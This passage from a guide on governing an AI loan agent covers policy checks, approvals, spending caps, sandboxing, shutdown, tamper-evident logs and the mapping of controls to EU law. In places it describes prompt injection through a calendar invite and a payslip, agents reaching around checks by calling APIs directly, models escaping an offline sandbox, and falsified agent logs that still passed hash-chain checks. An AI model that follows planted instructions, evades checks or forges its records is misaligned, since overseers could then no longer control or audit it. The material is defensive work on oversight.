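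| In a wrapper around each tool | The tool's arguments | Hidden side effects of the tool |
| At a gateway in front of the tools | The token, the operation and the record requested | The task, and whether untrusted text led to the call |
| Around the agent's computing environment | Files, network connections and running programs | Whether a permitted call suits the task |
| In the system that receives the call | The operation and the credential | Usually the rest of the task |

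Checks close to the data or the money are harder for an agent to get around than checks close to the model, but they can use less information about the task.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One calendar invitation includes a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent proposes to look up the salary and then send an email. A check in the software that runs the agent can block both calls without recognising the text as an attack, because the user gave permission only to read the calendar and the request came from an untrusted invitation.

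A gateway in front of the email service, by contrast, receives a valid token and an outside address. Unless the token also describes the task, the gateway must either block all outside email or let this message through. So the lender needs at least two checks. One in the agent's software would apply rules about the task, and one in the payment system would refuse any payment over €5,000 or to an unverified account, however the request arrived.

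### Why some rules need the path

Kaptein and colleagues offer a formal account of these checks. They call the ordered steps an agent has taken so far its path, and define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. For the loan agent, the inputs are:

- *A*, the agent's identity, with details such as its owner, purpose and risk category;
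- *P*, the path, meaning each completed step with its input and output;
- *s\**, the proposed action, such as a €3,000 payment to a given account;
- *Σ*, the organisation's state, meaning facts that one agent's path doesn't contain, such as the total that all the lender's agents have paid out today.

Most practical policies return only 0 or 1. Ordinary access control, for example, returns 0 if the tool is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't, ignoring the path, the arguments and the organisation's state. An instruction to the model isn't a policy in this sense, because it changes which actions the model is likely to propose but doesn't evaluate them.

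Suppose the lender adds a tool that sends email, so that the agent can ask employers to confirm applicants' jobs. It also adopts a rule against sending any external message after reading health data. Two runs might go as follows:

| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the application | Reads the application |
| 2 | Queries the credit bureau | Reads the account history, which shows payments to a clinic |
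| 3 | Proposes an email to the employer | Proposes the same email to the employer |
| Result | Allow | Block |

The third step is identical in both runs, and the agent has permission for every tool it uses. A check that uses only the email can't distinguish the runs. Scanning the email for medical words wouldn't solve this, because the model could write that the applicant "has had a difficult few months". The check needs a record of what the agent read earlier.

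The software can keep a few values for each task, such as whether the agent has read health data and whether a person has approved anything, so it doesn't need to reread the whole path at every step. When the account tool returns a record of a payment to a clinic, the software sets the first value to "yes" and keeps it there until the task ends.

This depends on correct labels. If the clinic's payments appear under a doctor's name, the software may not recognise them as health data. The rule can also block harmless messages, since the email to the employer might contain nothing from the account history. More elaborate systems follow individual pieces of data through the task and check whether they reach the message. Zhou and Zhang describe one, CaMeL, that separates planning from data processing to track which values depend on which. Such tracking would block fewer useful emails but takes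 more work to build.

Checking one agent's path is sometimes not enough. If one agent reads the account history and gives a summary to a second agent, the second agent's path shows no health data unless the label is passed on with the summary. The organisation's state can hold that label. The same problem arises if an agent keeps notes between tasks, which is another reason for the lender to clear the loan agent's memory after each application.

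### Combining several policies

When an action falls under several policies, Kaptein and colleagues combine the probabilities of violating each one into a single score. They multiply the probabilities that each policy is not violated, then subtract the product from 1. If the probabilities of violation are 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.28.

If any policy returns 1, the total is 1, so low scores elsewhere can't dilute a definite violation. Small scores also add up, so ten policies that each return 0.05 give a total of about 0.40, which may be enough to block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula treats the policies as independent, so if several of them respond to the same unreadable payslip, it counts one problem several times.

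The paper's overall aim is to get as much useful work as possible from all of a firm's agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit the firm sets. The limit alone would be a poor aim, because software that blocked everything would always meet it.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A probability doesn't measure how much an error would cost. Kaptein and colleagues leave costs out of their basic formula but note that a firm can easily add them.

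Suppose a payment has a 2% chance of being wrong, a wrong payment loses the whole loan, and a loan officer's review costs €8. For a €5,000 loan, the expected loss is €100, which is more than the review costs, so the software holds the payment for an officer. For a €200 loan, the expected loss is €4, so the payment proceeds without review. The expected loss equals the cost of review for a €400 loan.

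The cut-off depends on estimates that could be wrong. If the chance of error is actually 5%, the expected loss on the €200 loan is €10 and the lender should review it. The calculation also assumes that officers catch every error. If they catch only half, reviewing the €5,000 loan prevents €50 of expected loss, which is still more than the €8 the review costs, but the cut-off rises to €800. The calculation counts only the lender's losses, and a €200 loan that someone can't afford may harm them far more than it harms the lender.

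The lender should apply the expected-loss test only to actions that have already passed every legal rule. A refusal based on health data without explicit consent or another legal ground is unlawful however small the expected fine, so the policy should return 1 and the software should block the action at any amount. The lender also can't use the test to avoid a legal duty to act. An applicant who contests an automated refusal of a €200 loan is entitled to human intervention even if it costs more than the lender could earn from the loan.

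### Approval steps

When the software holds a payment, the officer needs more information than "Allow this payment?" to judge it. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the action, the system it affects, the arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the permission the agent relies on. For the loan agent, the screen might show a €5,000 payment to an account opened two days ago, with an income figure that comes only from an uploaded payslip. The officer should be able to approve once, correct the details, narrow the permission or refuse.

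The approval has to apply to that exact payment. Otherwise, the agent could change the account number after the officer approves it. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP in which the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches that description. Approvals should also expire, because the applicant may withdraw or the bureau may report a new debt while the payment is waiting.

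The agent must not be able to supply the approval itself. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a method in which the identity system sends the request to a device the user registered earlier and issues the agent's token only after the user agrees there. Text in the agent's input should never count as approval. A document containing the words "approved by the branch manager" might help an officer understand the case, but it can't authorise a payment.

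People who get too many approval requests stop reading them. NIST compares this with an attack in which a criminal who has someone's password keeps sending login prompts to their phone until they tap "approve". Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping calls that carry out the same decision. A loan officer could approve a loan and its payment together, and the software would request approval again only if the amount or the account changed.

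Surapani and colleagues would let an agent make low-risk reads with a narrow token, have the receiving system check medium-risk actions, and require fresh approval for payments, deletions, external messages and changes to permissions. This is stricter than the €400 cut-off because an officer would have to approve every loan payment. The lender could start with these rules and use the results to estimate its error rate, which it needs for the expected-loss test.

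### Spending caps

A cap limits the total damage even if each payment looks acceptable, but it is easy to get wrong when several copies of an agent run at once. Suppose the lender allows €100,000 in payments a day and has already paid out €97,000. Two copies of the loan agent each propose a €2,000 payment at the same moment. Both payments pass the check because each is below the remaining €3,000, and the lender ends the day €1,000 over its cap.

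Zhou and Zhang fix this by checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in one indivisible step. The first copy reserves €2,000, which leaves €1,000, so the software refuses the second.

Retrying a payment can also pay the loan twice, because the first attempt may have gone through even if the payment system didn't respond in time. Ordinary programs send the same identifier with each attempt, which lets the payment system recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead respond to a failure by proposing two payments of €1,000, each with a new identifier. The lender's software should therefore create the identifier from the loan number and refuse any payment that would bring the total above the approved loan.

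The lender should keep the €2,000 reserved until it knows whether the first payment went through. Releasing it earlier would let the lender fund other loans with money that may already have been paid out.

### Isolation, reversal and shutdown

Isolation limits what the agent can reach if the other controls fail. The lender can run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment where it can't access other files and can connect only to the systems behind its five tools. A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting the lender's files, but it doesn't check whether a permitted payment is correct. The lender also needs to test the sandbox, because isolation can fail. Anthropic found that its models had reached the internet when they were supposed to be offline.

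Keeping credentials away from the agent also helps. As with the bureau's key, other software can hold the payment key and should add it only to calls that have passed the check.

Some actions can be reversed, but often only for a while. The lender can cancel a payment that is still in a queue, but once the payment system has the request, only that system can stop it. Cancelling the agent's token at that point prevents further requests but doesn't stop the first. An email to an employer can't be recalled once it arrives. Delaying some actions can therefore be useful. For example, if payments above a certain amount wait an hour, the lender has time to act on a fraud alert.

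Shutting down an agent takes more than stopping the model. The lender has to:

- refuse new tool calls and cancel the agent's tokens, including any that other agents obtained through it;
- stop other agents that are working on its tasks;
- cancel queued payments and messages;
- find out what happened to requests that haven't received an answer;
- restrict the use of data the agent has already copied.

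The lender should be able to stop a single task as well as the whole agent. Otherwise staff may hesitate to stop a suspicious payment because doing so would hold up hundreds of other applications.

### Scores that aren't real probabilities

Kaptein and colleagues' paper is a conceptual proposal with no experimental results. Kaptein and Khan have an interest in the approach because they are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine along these lines. But they acknowledge its main weakness, which is that nobody yet has enough labelled records to check whether the scores are accurate. If a policy returns 0.7, about 70% of such actions should turn out to be violations. Kyvvu's own software treats the scores as measures of severity instead.

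When an agent proposes to send data outside the firm, one of the paper's example policies divides the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data the agent has read by the highest possible level. Data at level 3 of 4 gives 0.75. That number comes from a rating scale and doesn't imply that three in four such messages are violations, so multiplying it by €5,000 wouldn't give a meaningful expected loss.

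The lender can avoid much of this by using yes-or-no rules where possible and estimates only for errors it can count. If officers review 1,000 randomly chosen payments and find 20 that are wrong, the lender has some basis for its 2%, at least until the model or the applicants change. It can also run a new rule for a few weeks without enforcing it, as Kaptein and colleagues recommend, to see how many legitimate payments the rule would have blocked.

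### Calls that avoid the check

A policy check controls only the actions that pass through it. An agent that can write and run code might call the payment API directly, or hide several actions in one script that the check treats as a single step. Kaptein and colleagues therefore assume that the firm has built its systems to enforce the policies, since the policies can't guarantee this themselves. The loan agent doesn't run code, which removes the most obvious way around the check. The lender should also make sure the payment system accepts requests only from the gateway.

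If the lender uses another company's agent, it may get logs but no way to intervene before a call runs. The lender can then detect violations and complain about them, but not prevent them. If the agent pays out money, that is a good reason to choose a different supplier.

An agent can also follow a rule and still defeat its purpose. It might combine harmless facts into something sensitive. For example, it could work out from a person's location, calendar and contacts that they are seeing a doctor. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that uses a task's purpose to limit what an agent learns over the whole task. Limiting how many records the agent may read is a crude substitute, but it restricts how much information the agent can combine.

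### The checker as a target

Anyone who takes over the policy check can approve payments for every agent that relies on it. Without breaking in, an employee who can edit the rules could raise the limit from €5,000 to €50,000 for all the agents at once. The lender should require a second person to approve each rule change, keep old versions of the rules, and prevent the agents from writing to the rules or the data they depend on. A separate limit in the payment system would still stop a €50,000 loan if someone changed the rules.

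The check can also break down. The lender must then either stop all payments or let them through unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping payments to be the only acceptable default where regulation requires the check. Applicants would have to wait for their money, so the lender needs a backup system and enough loan officers to handle urgent cases by hand. Without them, staff will be under pressure to switch the check off, and an attacker could create that pressure by overloading the check.

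## What must a record contain to count as evidence?

A policy check returns a decision on every proposed call, but the decision is useful later only if the lender records it. If an applicant disputes a refusal after eight months, nobody at the lender will remember the task. Whoever settles the dispute will depend on the trace, so it must contain the right details, and other people must be able to trust those details.

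### The fields of a trace

Each entry in a trace covers one step of the task. For the loan agent, an entry needs these fields:

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Which agent acted, and with which model and instructions? |
| User or authority | Who or what entitled it to act? |
| Time | When did the model propose the call, and when did the call finish? |
| Data read | What information did the agent have? |
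| Proposed call | Which tool did the model ask for, with which arguments? |
| Policy version and result | Which rules applied, and what did each one return? |
| Approver | Who approved the call, if anyone did? |
| Outcome | What actually happened? |

The entry also needs a task number and an identifier for the call. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a policy system that stores such an identifier with the call's input, the policy version and the result of every rule. If the lender sends the same identifier to the payment system, an investigator can match the two logs.

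The proposed call and the outcome need separate fields because they can differ. If the payment system times out during a proposed €3,000 payment, the outcome is unknown. A lender that logged only completed calls would also have no record of the calls its policy check blocked, which are some of its best evidence that the check works.

Arguments are easy to leave out of a record. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (IETF, 2026), a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, sets seven minimum fields for agents' audit logs, including the agent, the user it acts for, the action and the time. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a new version. Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that the new version's minimum fields still omit arguments such as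 a message's recipient. An entry could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the loan agent ordered a payment, but not the amount or the account.

The authority field matters because, without it, a log can look the same regardless of who delegated the task, as *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) notes. Another IETF draft proposes that systems pass on the information linking a user's intent to the delegation, the permission and the action.

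### A refusal, written out

Suppose an applicant asks for €3,000 and the agent refuses. The entry for that step might look like this:

```
task:           application 7731
call id:        7731-5
proposed at:    2028-03-06 10:02:14
finished at:    2028-03-06 10:02:15
agent:          loan-agent 2.4, model of 15 January 2028
authority:      applicant's form, submitted 09:58
data read:      payslip (doc 88)
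                account history, 3 months (doc 89)
                credit bureau result (doc 90)
proposed call:  record_decision(decision = refuse, amount = 3000,
                  monthly_income = 1900, bureau_score = 612)
policy:         version 14
                  bureau result valid -> pass
                  payslip readable    -> pass
                  decision            -> allow
approver:       none
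outcome:        refusal recorded
```

Writing "none" under approver is safer than leaving a blank, which could also mean that the software failed to save a name.

When an officer does approve a call, the lender should have its approval system fill in this field. Zhao gives a hypothetical example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the server that issues permissions has no record of one. The confirmation shows only that the interface registered a click under somebody's account.

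### Shared formats

The lender will find traces hard to search if every supplier names the fields differently. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has conventions for generative AI. Its *Inside the LLM Call* shows one task as a tree of "spans", each covering a single timed operation. The loan agent would have one span for the whole application and, below it, a span for each model request and each tool call. The project's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's name, identifier and version.

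OpenTelemetry's conventions help most with finding slow or faulty software, and their default settings don't produce good evidence. In *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a tool call's arguments and results are optional because they may be sensitive, and there is no field for a policy result or an approver. With the defaults, the lender would know that the agent called the payment tool at 10:02 but not how much it paid. The lender would have to switch on the optional fields and add its own for policy and approval.

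Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save storage. A sample is enough to spot a slow tool, but a lender that kept one trace in ten would have no record of about 90% of its loan refusals.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and were still marked "Development", with no official release, on 21 August. If a field is renamed, a search for the old name could miss newer traces without producing an error, so the lender should store the conventions' version with each trace. Formal standards for logging AI systems may arrive sooner. In September, Zhao found that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was under approval.

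### How a hash chain reveals changes

Logs that reveal tampering, which the ICO has asked firms about, usually rely on a hash function. This turns any text into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the text changes the hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a different text that has the same hash. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

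h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)

H is the hash function, h_(i−1) is the previous record's hash, and || joins the two pieces of data. The chain begins with an agreed value, h_0.

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to compute by hand, but a simple function shows the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the record and keeps the last three digits. The starting hash, h_0, is 0, and three records hold the applicant's bureau score, monthly income and refused loan amount. Someone at the lender later lowers the recorded income from €1,900 to €1,200 to make the refusal look better justified.

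| Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bureau score: 612 | 7 × 0 + 612 = **612** | **612** |
| 2. Income: 1,900, changed to 1,200 | 7 × 612 + 1,900 = 6,**184** | 7 × 612 + 1,200 = 5,**484** |
| 3. Loan refused: 3,000 | 7 × 184 + 3,000 = 4,**288** | 7 × 484 + 3,000 = 6,**388** |

The log still holds the original hashes 612, 184 and 288. An auditor who recalculates them gets 484 for the income record instead of 184. If the employee replaces the stored 184 with 484, the income record passes but the loan record fails, because its recalculated hash is now 388 instead of 288. To hide the change, the employee would have to replace every later hash too.

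The toy function would be useless in practice, since an income of €2,900 also gives 184. With SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find another input that gives the same hash.

### What the chain misses

A hash chain can't show that an event was never logged. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs a coding agent write false records. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check.

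Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model proposed several at once, the program rejected the reply without saving the reply or recording the rejection. This problem or a similar one affected 19 of the 28 runs with one model, but the records still looked complete.

A chain doesn't reveal whether records are missing from its end either. If someone deletes the loan record, the two before it still verify. Numbering the records wouldn't help, because 1 and 2 form a complete sequence. Whoever controls the whole log can also rewrite it. For example, the employee could store 612, 484 and 388, and the altered log would pass verification.

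The lender can make deletions and rewrites detectable by giving its latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. If the auditor holds 288, a log that ends in 184 or 388 will not match. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), which proposes a gateway with a hash-chained log, acknowledges that a full rewrite by a privileged user can be detected only with such an outside copy.

The lender could still rewrite any record newer than the last hash it lodged. If it handles 400 applications over an eight-hour day and lodges a hash every hour, it could rewrite the records of up to about 50 applications at any time.

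*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing hashes of records on a blockchain, but claims only that this can prove a record existed when its hash was stored and hasn't changed since. A record that was already false when the lender stored its hash would still pass this check.

### A second record

Detecting omissions from an agent's log requires a second record that the agent's own software doesn't write. Dai and colleagues recorded everything that passed between that software and the model, then checked each log against the other. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, this comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

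AI models that read only the agent's log did much worse in a separate test. One flagged 49% of the altered records. Another flagged 85% of them, but also 42% of the clean ones. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The lender already has part of a second record. The credit bureau logs queries and the payment system logs payments, so comparing those logs with the agent's traces every night would reveal a payment missing from the traces. A refusal is harder to check because it may leave no mark outside the lender. For refusals, the lender could check that each form in the web server's list of submissions has an outcome. This would also find applications that the agent closed as incomplete.

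The gateway can prevent some gaps by blocking any call it can't record, but then the lender can't pay out loans while its logging system is down.

Zhao points out that disproving a claim from such records takes less evidence than proving it. Suppose the lender claims that an officer approved every payment over €4,000 in March. One such payment with no approval in a complete approval log disproves the claim. Proving it takes evidence that the lender has found every such payment and that each has an approval. If the approval log for one afternoon is lost, the auditor should name the missing log and report that the records can't show whether that afternoon's payments were approved. The loss is a failure of record-keeping, but it doesn't prove that officers skipped the approvals.

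### From a record to a legal finding

A log can be complete and unaltered and still not contain the answer a court needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report (Janssen, July 2026), examines this problem for yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a person could have intervened. It argues that to answer such a question, a record must contain a label that connects the event to the relevant legal category, such as "health data". The record must also contain the relation that the answer depends on, such as which data a decision drew on or whether a permission was still valid when the agent used it.

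Janssen applies this test to four kinds of question. Here they are, adapted to the refusal of application 7731:

| Question | What the entry shows | What it would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Did health data leave the lender's systems? | The agent read three months of account history | A label on any health data; whether another company's servers ran the model |
| Could an officer have stopped the refusal? | Nobody approved it | Which officer had the power to stop it, and how long the officer had |
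| Did payments to a clinic feed into the refusal? | The account history was one of three sources | A label on those payments; a link from them to the refusal |
| Was the agent's permission valid? | An applicant's form started the task | The limits of the permission, its start and end, and any withdrawal |

In the question about the clinic, the entry would be the same whether the account tool removed payments to clinics before the model read the history or left them in, so nobody could tell from the entry which had happened. Adding a hash chain or thousands more entries of the same kind wouldn't help.

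Janssen concludes that a bare log may satisfy part of the AI Act's recording duty in Article 12 without showing that effective human oversight under Article 14 was possible. In this case, the log doesn't show whether the officer had an hour to stop the refusal or no chance at all. Janssen doesn't claim that the Act prescribes a particular format, or that labels and relations are enough. A label can be wrong, and a firm can describe its own conduct dishonestly.

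The argument is sound, but it is close to true by definition, since nobody can answer a question from a record that doesn't contain the answer. Its practical value depends on whether the logs firms keep lack this information. Janssen has designed an experiment that would help test this. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases, one using a bare log, one using a log that also shows where data came from, and one using a log with legal labels as well. If the panel with the bare log did as well as the panel with the labels, the criterion would be false or trivial. The July report contains no results.

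Courts can also look beyond the log. If the entry gave the account tool's version, an expert could read that version's code to see whether it removed clinic payments. Janssen allows for this by accepting the information in any equivalent form. The lender therefore doesn't have to attach a legal label to every event, but it must keep enough information to work out the labels later, including old versions of its tools and the rota of officers on duty.

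A court can decide what probably happened without being certain, or rule against the side that had to prove its case and failed to. The GDPR requires the lender to be able to show that it complied, so a gap in the log will often hurt the lender more than the applicant.

Janssen's test does not cover the important question of whether the agent refuses one ethnic group more often than another. No single entry can settle that question, because the answer depends on many decisions.

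### The model's stated reasons

The lender could add the model's stated reason to the entry, such as "income too low for the amount requested". This would record what the model wrote, but it would be weak evidence of why the model refused the loan. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing ensures that the explanation matches what produced the decision. If the payslip contained a hidden instruction to refuse the loan, the agent might follow it and still write that the income was too low.

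An agent's plausible explanation can also mislead the people or models that review its log. Dai and colleagues call an agent's own words "narration" and don't count them as corroboration. They asked AI models to read agents' logs, cite passages as evidence and label where each passage came from. The models overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's narration.

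How a reviewer words the question also matters. When Dai and colleagues asked one model what had happened in the 14 runs whose records contained an invented sentence, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time. When asked directly whether the records were faithful, the same model flagged all 14, but it also flagged 5 of 13 honest records, so a flag didn't prove that a record was unfaithful.

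A lender might rerun the application at different incomes to explain a refusal, and this also tests a stated reason. If the agent still refused at a much higher income, low income would be a poor explanation. Even a clear result wouldn't prove what happened in the original run.

The agent's reasoning can still be worth keeping as a lead. If it mentions an instruction that appears only in an uploaded document, an investigator knows to check that document.

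### Complete logs and data protection

A trace detailed enough to answer most of these questions would contain a lot of personal data. The lender has to reconcile keeping that trace with data minimisation and with the GDPR's limit on how long it can store personal data, while other laws set minimum retention periods for logs.

Some details are easy to leave out. The IETF draft recommends logging an access token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself, which a thief could use. Documents are harder, because they may be the only proof of what the agent read. The lender has four main options, and can combine them:

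| Option | In the refusal entry | What the lender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software removes names, account numbers and clinic payments before saving the text | It can't check whether the removed text affected the decision, and may delete an attacker's hidden instruction |
| References in place of content | The entry holds "doc 88", and the payslip is in another store | The entry proves much less if someone deletes or replaces the payslip |
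| Separate access | Engineers see times and errors; only investigators can open documents | Investigations take longer, and the lender still holds all the data |
| Fixed retention | Software deletes documents after a set period | It can't check the facts behind a later complaint |

OpenTelemetry recommends references for live systems that handle sensitive data, because a separate store can have its own access rules. The lender should add the payslip's hash to the entry so an investigator can tell whether the document in the store is the one the agent read.

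Deleting data can conflict with a hash chain. If the lender erases the income from a record, recalculating the hash gives a different result, just as it would after tampering. Kodathala's gateway avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content. When someone has a right to erasure, the gateway clears the encrypted content but keeps the rest of the row, and the chain still verifies. An auditor can then confirm that the record existed and where it came in the sequence, but can no longer read the income.

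Hashes can also leak information. If the lender hashed only a monthly income in whole euros, someone could hash every figure up to €10,000 in well under a second and find the match. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing it prevents this, as long as the lender keeps the value secret and deletes it along with the data.

The retention period can decide a dispute. Suppose the lender deletes documents after six months but keeps the entries for three years. An applicant who complains after eight months can learn that the agent used an income of €1,900, but nobody can check whether the payslip showed €2,900. The lender would do better to keep the documents for as long as applicants can bring a claim, under restricted access, and to suspend deletion for any application in dispute. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, but that wouldn't justify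 keeping every applicant's payslip indefinitely.

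## How is a control matched to a legal requirement?

The lender now has limits on its loan agent and records of what the agent did. To show a regulator that these satisfy a particular duty, someone has to compare them with the law clause by clause. People who skip this comparison, including some who publish mappings for others to rely on, tend to overstate what their controls satisfy.

### Start with what the agent does

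Nannini and colleagues set out a provider's compliance work in twelve steps, based on an inventory of the agent's external actions, data, connected systems and affected people. Co-author Adam Leon Smith summarizes this advice in a blog post as "Inventory first, classify second".

The inventory comes first because most agents share one design, a language model that calls tools, so the design reveals little about which laws apply. The same software could screen CVs, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act, or summarise meetings, for which the Act requires little beyond transparency. The paper gives examples of actions that bring eight EU laws into play:

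| What the agent does | Law | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a customer's order and logs the conversation | GDPR | Have a legal basis; keep little personal data in logs |
| Reads a smart meter and suggests ways to save energy | Data Act | Let the user obtain the data and pass it on |
| Demotes a post on a social platform | Digital Services Act | Give the person who posted it reasons |
| Runs as installed coding software with a network connection | Cyber Resilience Act | Design it securely; report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting |
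| Suggests diagnoses from patient notes | Medical Device Regulation | Pass a conformity assessment |
| Repairs control systems at an energy company | NIS2 Directive | Report incidents within 24 hours |
| Runs a marketplace for users' data | Data Governance Act | Notify the authorities; stay neutral |
| Advises a client to sell investments, based on stale data | Product Liability Directive | Compensate the client for the loss |

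The last row is wrong because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the client would have to claim under another law. The lender can use such a table to find relevant laws, but it still has to read them.

The loan agent's inventory starts with its five tools, but a list of tools omits where the data goes and whom the agent affects. When the agent reads an account history, the text also goes to the company that runs the model and into the trace. The GDPR applies to both copies, and if the lender is a bank, DORA's rules on technology suppliers also apply to sending the text to the model company. The people affected include the applicant's relatives and landlord, and anyone whose identity a fraudster uses.

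Nannini and colleagues also describe February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority that offers a quick test for a finished inventory. An agent should not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous actions that affect people without human oversight. The loan agent combines all three whenever it refuses an applicant by itself. It did better on Simon Willison's similar test because it has limited ways to send data out, but a refusal can hurt an applicant even if no data leaves the lender.

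A busy agent takes thousands of actions, too many to map one by one. The paper suggests sorting them into four levels: a domain, such as lending; a process, such as small consumer loans; a type of decision, such as a refusal; and a single action, such as the refusal of application 7731. Each level inherits the legal labels of the one above. The lender would attach Article 22 of the GDPR to refusals once, and every later refusal would carry the label. The lender could still add a stricter rule for some refusals, such as those where the applicant's score fell just short.

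### Turn each provision into tests

A whole article of law is usually too broad to match to anything. Article 22(3) of the GDPR, for example, requires "suitable measures" to protect people, including at least human intervention and the chance to express a view and contest the decision. The lender could split this into questions that someone can answer by checking:

- Can an applicant ask for a person to review the decision?
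- Does every request reach a loan officer, and how soon?
- Can the officer see the documents and change the decision?
- Can the applicant add a statement, and does the officer read it?

The four questions don't cover the words "suitable" and "at least", so the lender should keep another row for them. For example, an applicant who can't read the form may need help that's outside the four questions.

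Each question then needs a control, an owner, a test and evidence. For the question of whether requests reach an officer, the control is the review queue and the owner might be the head of lending. The test could be to send ten dummy requests a month, and the evidence would be their arrival times. If the lender has no control for a question, it records the gap, who will close it and by when.

The software company Clerk publishes a *Controls matrix* of its own SOC 2 controls with a similar layout. Each row gives the criterion, the control, its owner and where to find the evidence, so an outsider can question individual matches. One row puts firewall rules under CC8.1, the criterion on changes, with a snapshot of the settings as evidence. The snapshot shows the rules, but an auditor checking changes would want to know who approved them. The lender would also need columns for the test and for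 how much of the requirement each control covers.

Missing evidence needs its own label. EU AI Act Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act guide* describes an open-source checker that tends to report "not assessed" when evidence is missing and reports "non-compliant" when it finds a definite gap. This is sensible, because a lender that hasn't tested its queue doesn't know whether the queue works. But the checker's default checklist leaves out Articles 9, 12 and 26 of the AI Act, so a lender could complete it without considering risk management, logs or most of its duties as a deployer.

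### Five possible relations

Many mappings pair two items without stating how they are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a NIST report, gives the example of a standard's control on identity governance mapped to NIST's control on account management. Readers can't tell whether the two are equivalent, whether one is part of the other, or whether they merely overlap, so they have to read both. The report recommends that people who make mappings decide what the mapping is for, choose a style of relationship, and then assess and document each pair.

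One style comes from set theory. NIST's *Relationship*, a glossary entry, lists five possible relations between items in two documents. They also work for comparing a control with a requirement, if the lender thinks of the requirement as a set of things it must do:

- *Equal*: the control does everything the requirement asks and nothing else.
- *Superset*: the control does everything the requirement asks and more.
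- *Subset*: the control does part of what the requirement asks and nothing else.
- *Intersects*: the control does part of what the requirement asks, and other things besides.
- *Not related*: the control does nothing the requirement asks.

The first two mean that the control covers the whole requirement. If a control is a subset of a requirement, the requirement is a superset of the control, so a reader who reverses the direction will mistake a partial match for a complete one.

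Partial matches also don't carry over from one document to the next. Suppose a control does tasks 1 and 2, a standard requires tasks 2 and 3, and a law requires tasks 3 and 4. The control intersects the standard and the standard intersects the law, but the control does nothing that the law requires.

The purpose of a mapping affects how many matches it contains. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which wrote the SOC 2 criteria, has mapped them to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue in 385 pairs. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* includes 135 of those pairs, or 35%. The institute lists every related control, while Open Security Architecture had AI models rate each criterion three times and kept a control only if at least two ratings named it. The longer list is better for finding controls to consider, but counting its pairs would be a poor way to measure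 compliance.

### Formats that software can read

NIST runs a programme for publishing mappings in a standard form that both people and automated tools can use. Users can export its reference data as spreadsheets or in JSON, a common text format for data. NIST also maintains the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a set of formats for control catalogues, for descriptions of how a system implements the controls, and for assessment results. A real OSCAL file is long, but a simplified record of one match, in no official format, might look like this:

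```
{
  "requirement": "GDPR 22(3): human intervention",
  "role":        "controller",
  "control":     "review queue",
  "relation":    "subset",
  "owner":       "head of lending",
  "last_test":   "2028-02-14: 10 of 10 requests arrived",
  "gap":         "officers' authority not yet tested",
  "law_checked": "2028-01-10"
}
```

A program can use such records to list every control that hasn't been tested for three months, or every match that depends on an article the EU has just amended. Someone still has to judge whether to label a match "subset". Scarfone and colleagues hold that matching requirements written in ordinary prose, and using the resulting matches, both require human interpretation. AI models can draft these judgements, as they did for Open Security Architecture, but the lender needs a person who can defend them to a regulator.

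### Eight requirements for the loan agent

Suppose the lender is a bank, so that DORA applies. It built the loan agent for its own use, which makes it both provider and deployer under the AI Act. A shop that offers the bank's loans at its checkout has asked for a SOC 2 report. The lender compares its control software with eight requirements, each only part of a longer list of duties:

| Requirement | Software control | Relation | Evidence | What people still have to do |
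|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI Act Article 12(1), provider: the system can record events automatically throughout its life | The gateway logs every proposed call and blocks any it can't log | Superset | Test calls all appear; calls fail when logging is off | Investigate what the log shows |
| 2. AI Act Article 26(6), deployer: keep logs for at least six months | The store keeps entries for three years | Superset | Staff retrieve a seven-month-old entry | Decide how long the lender can justify keeping them |
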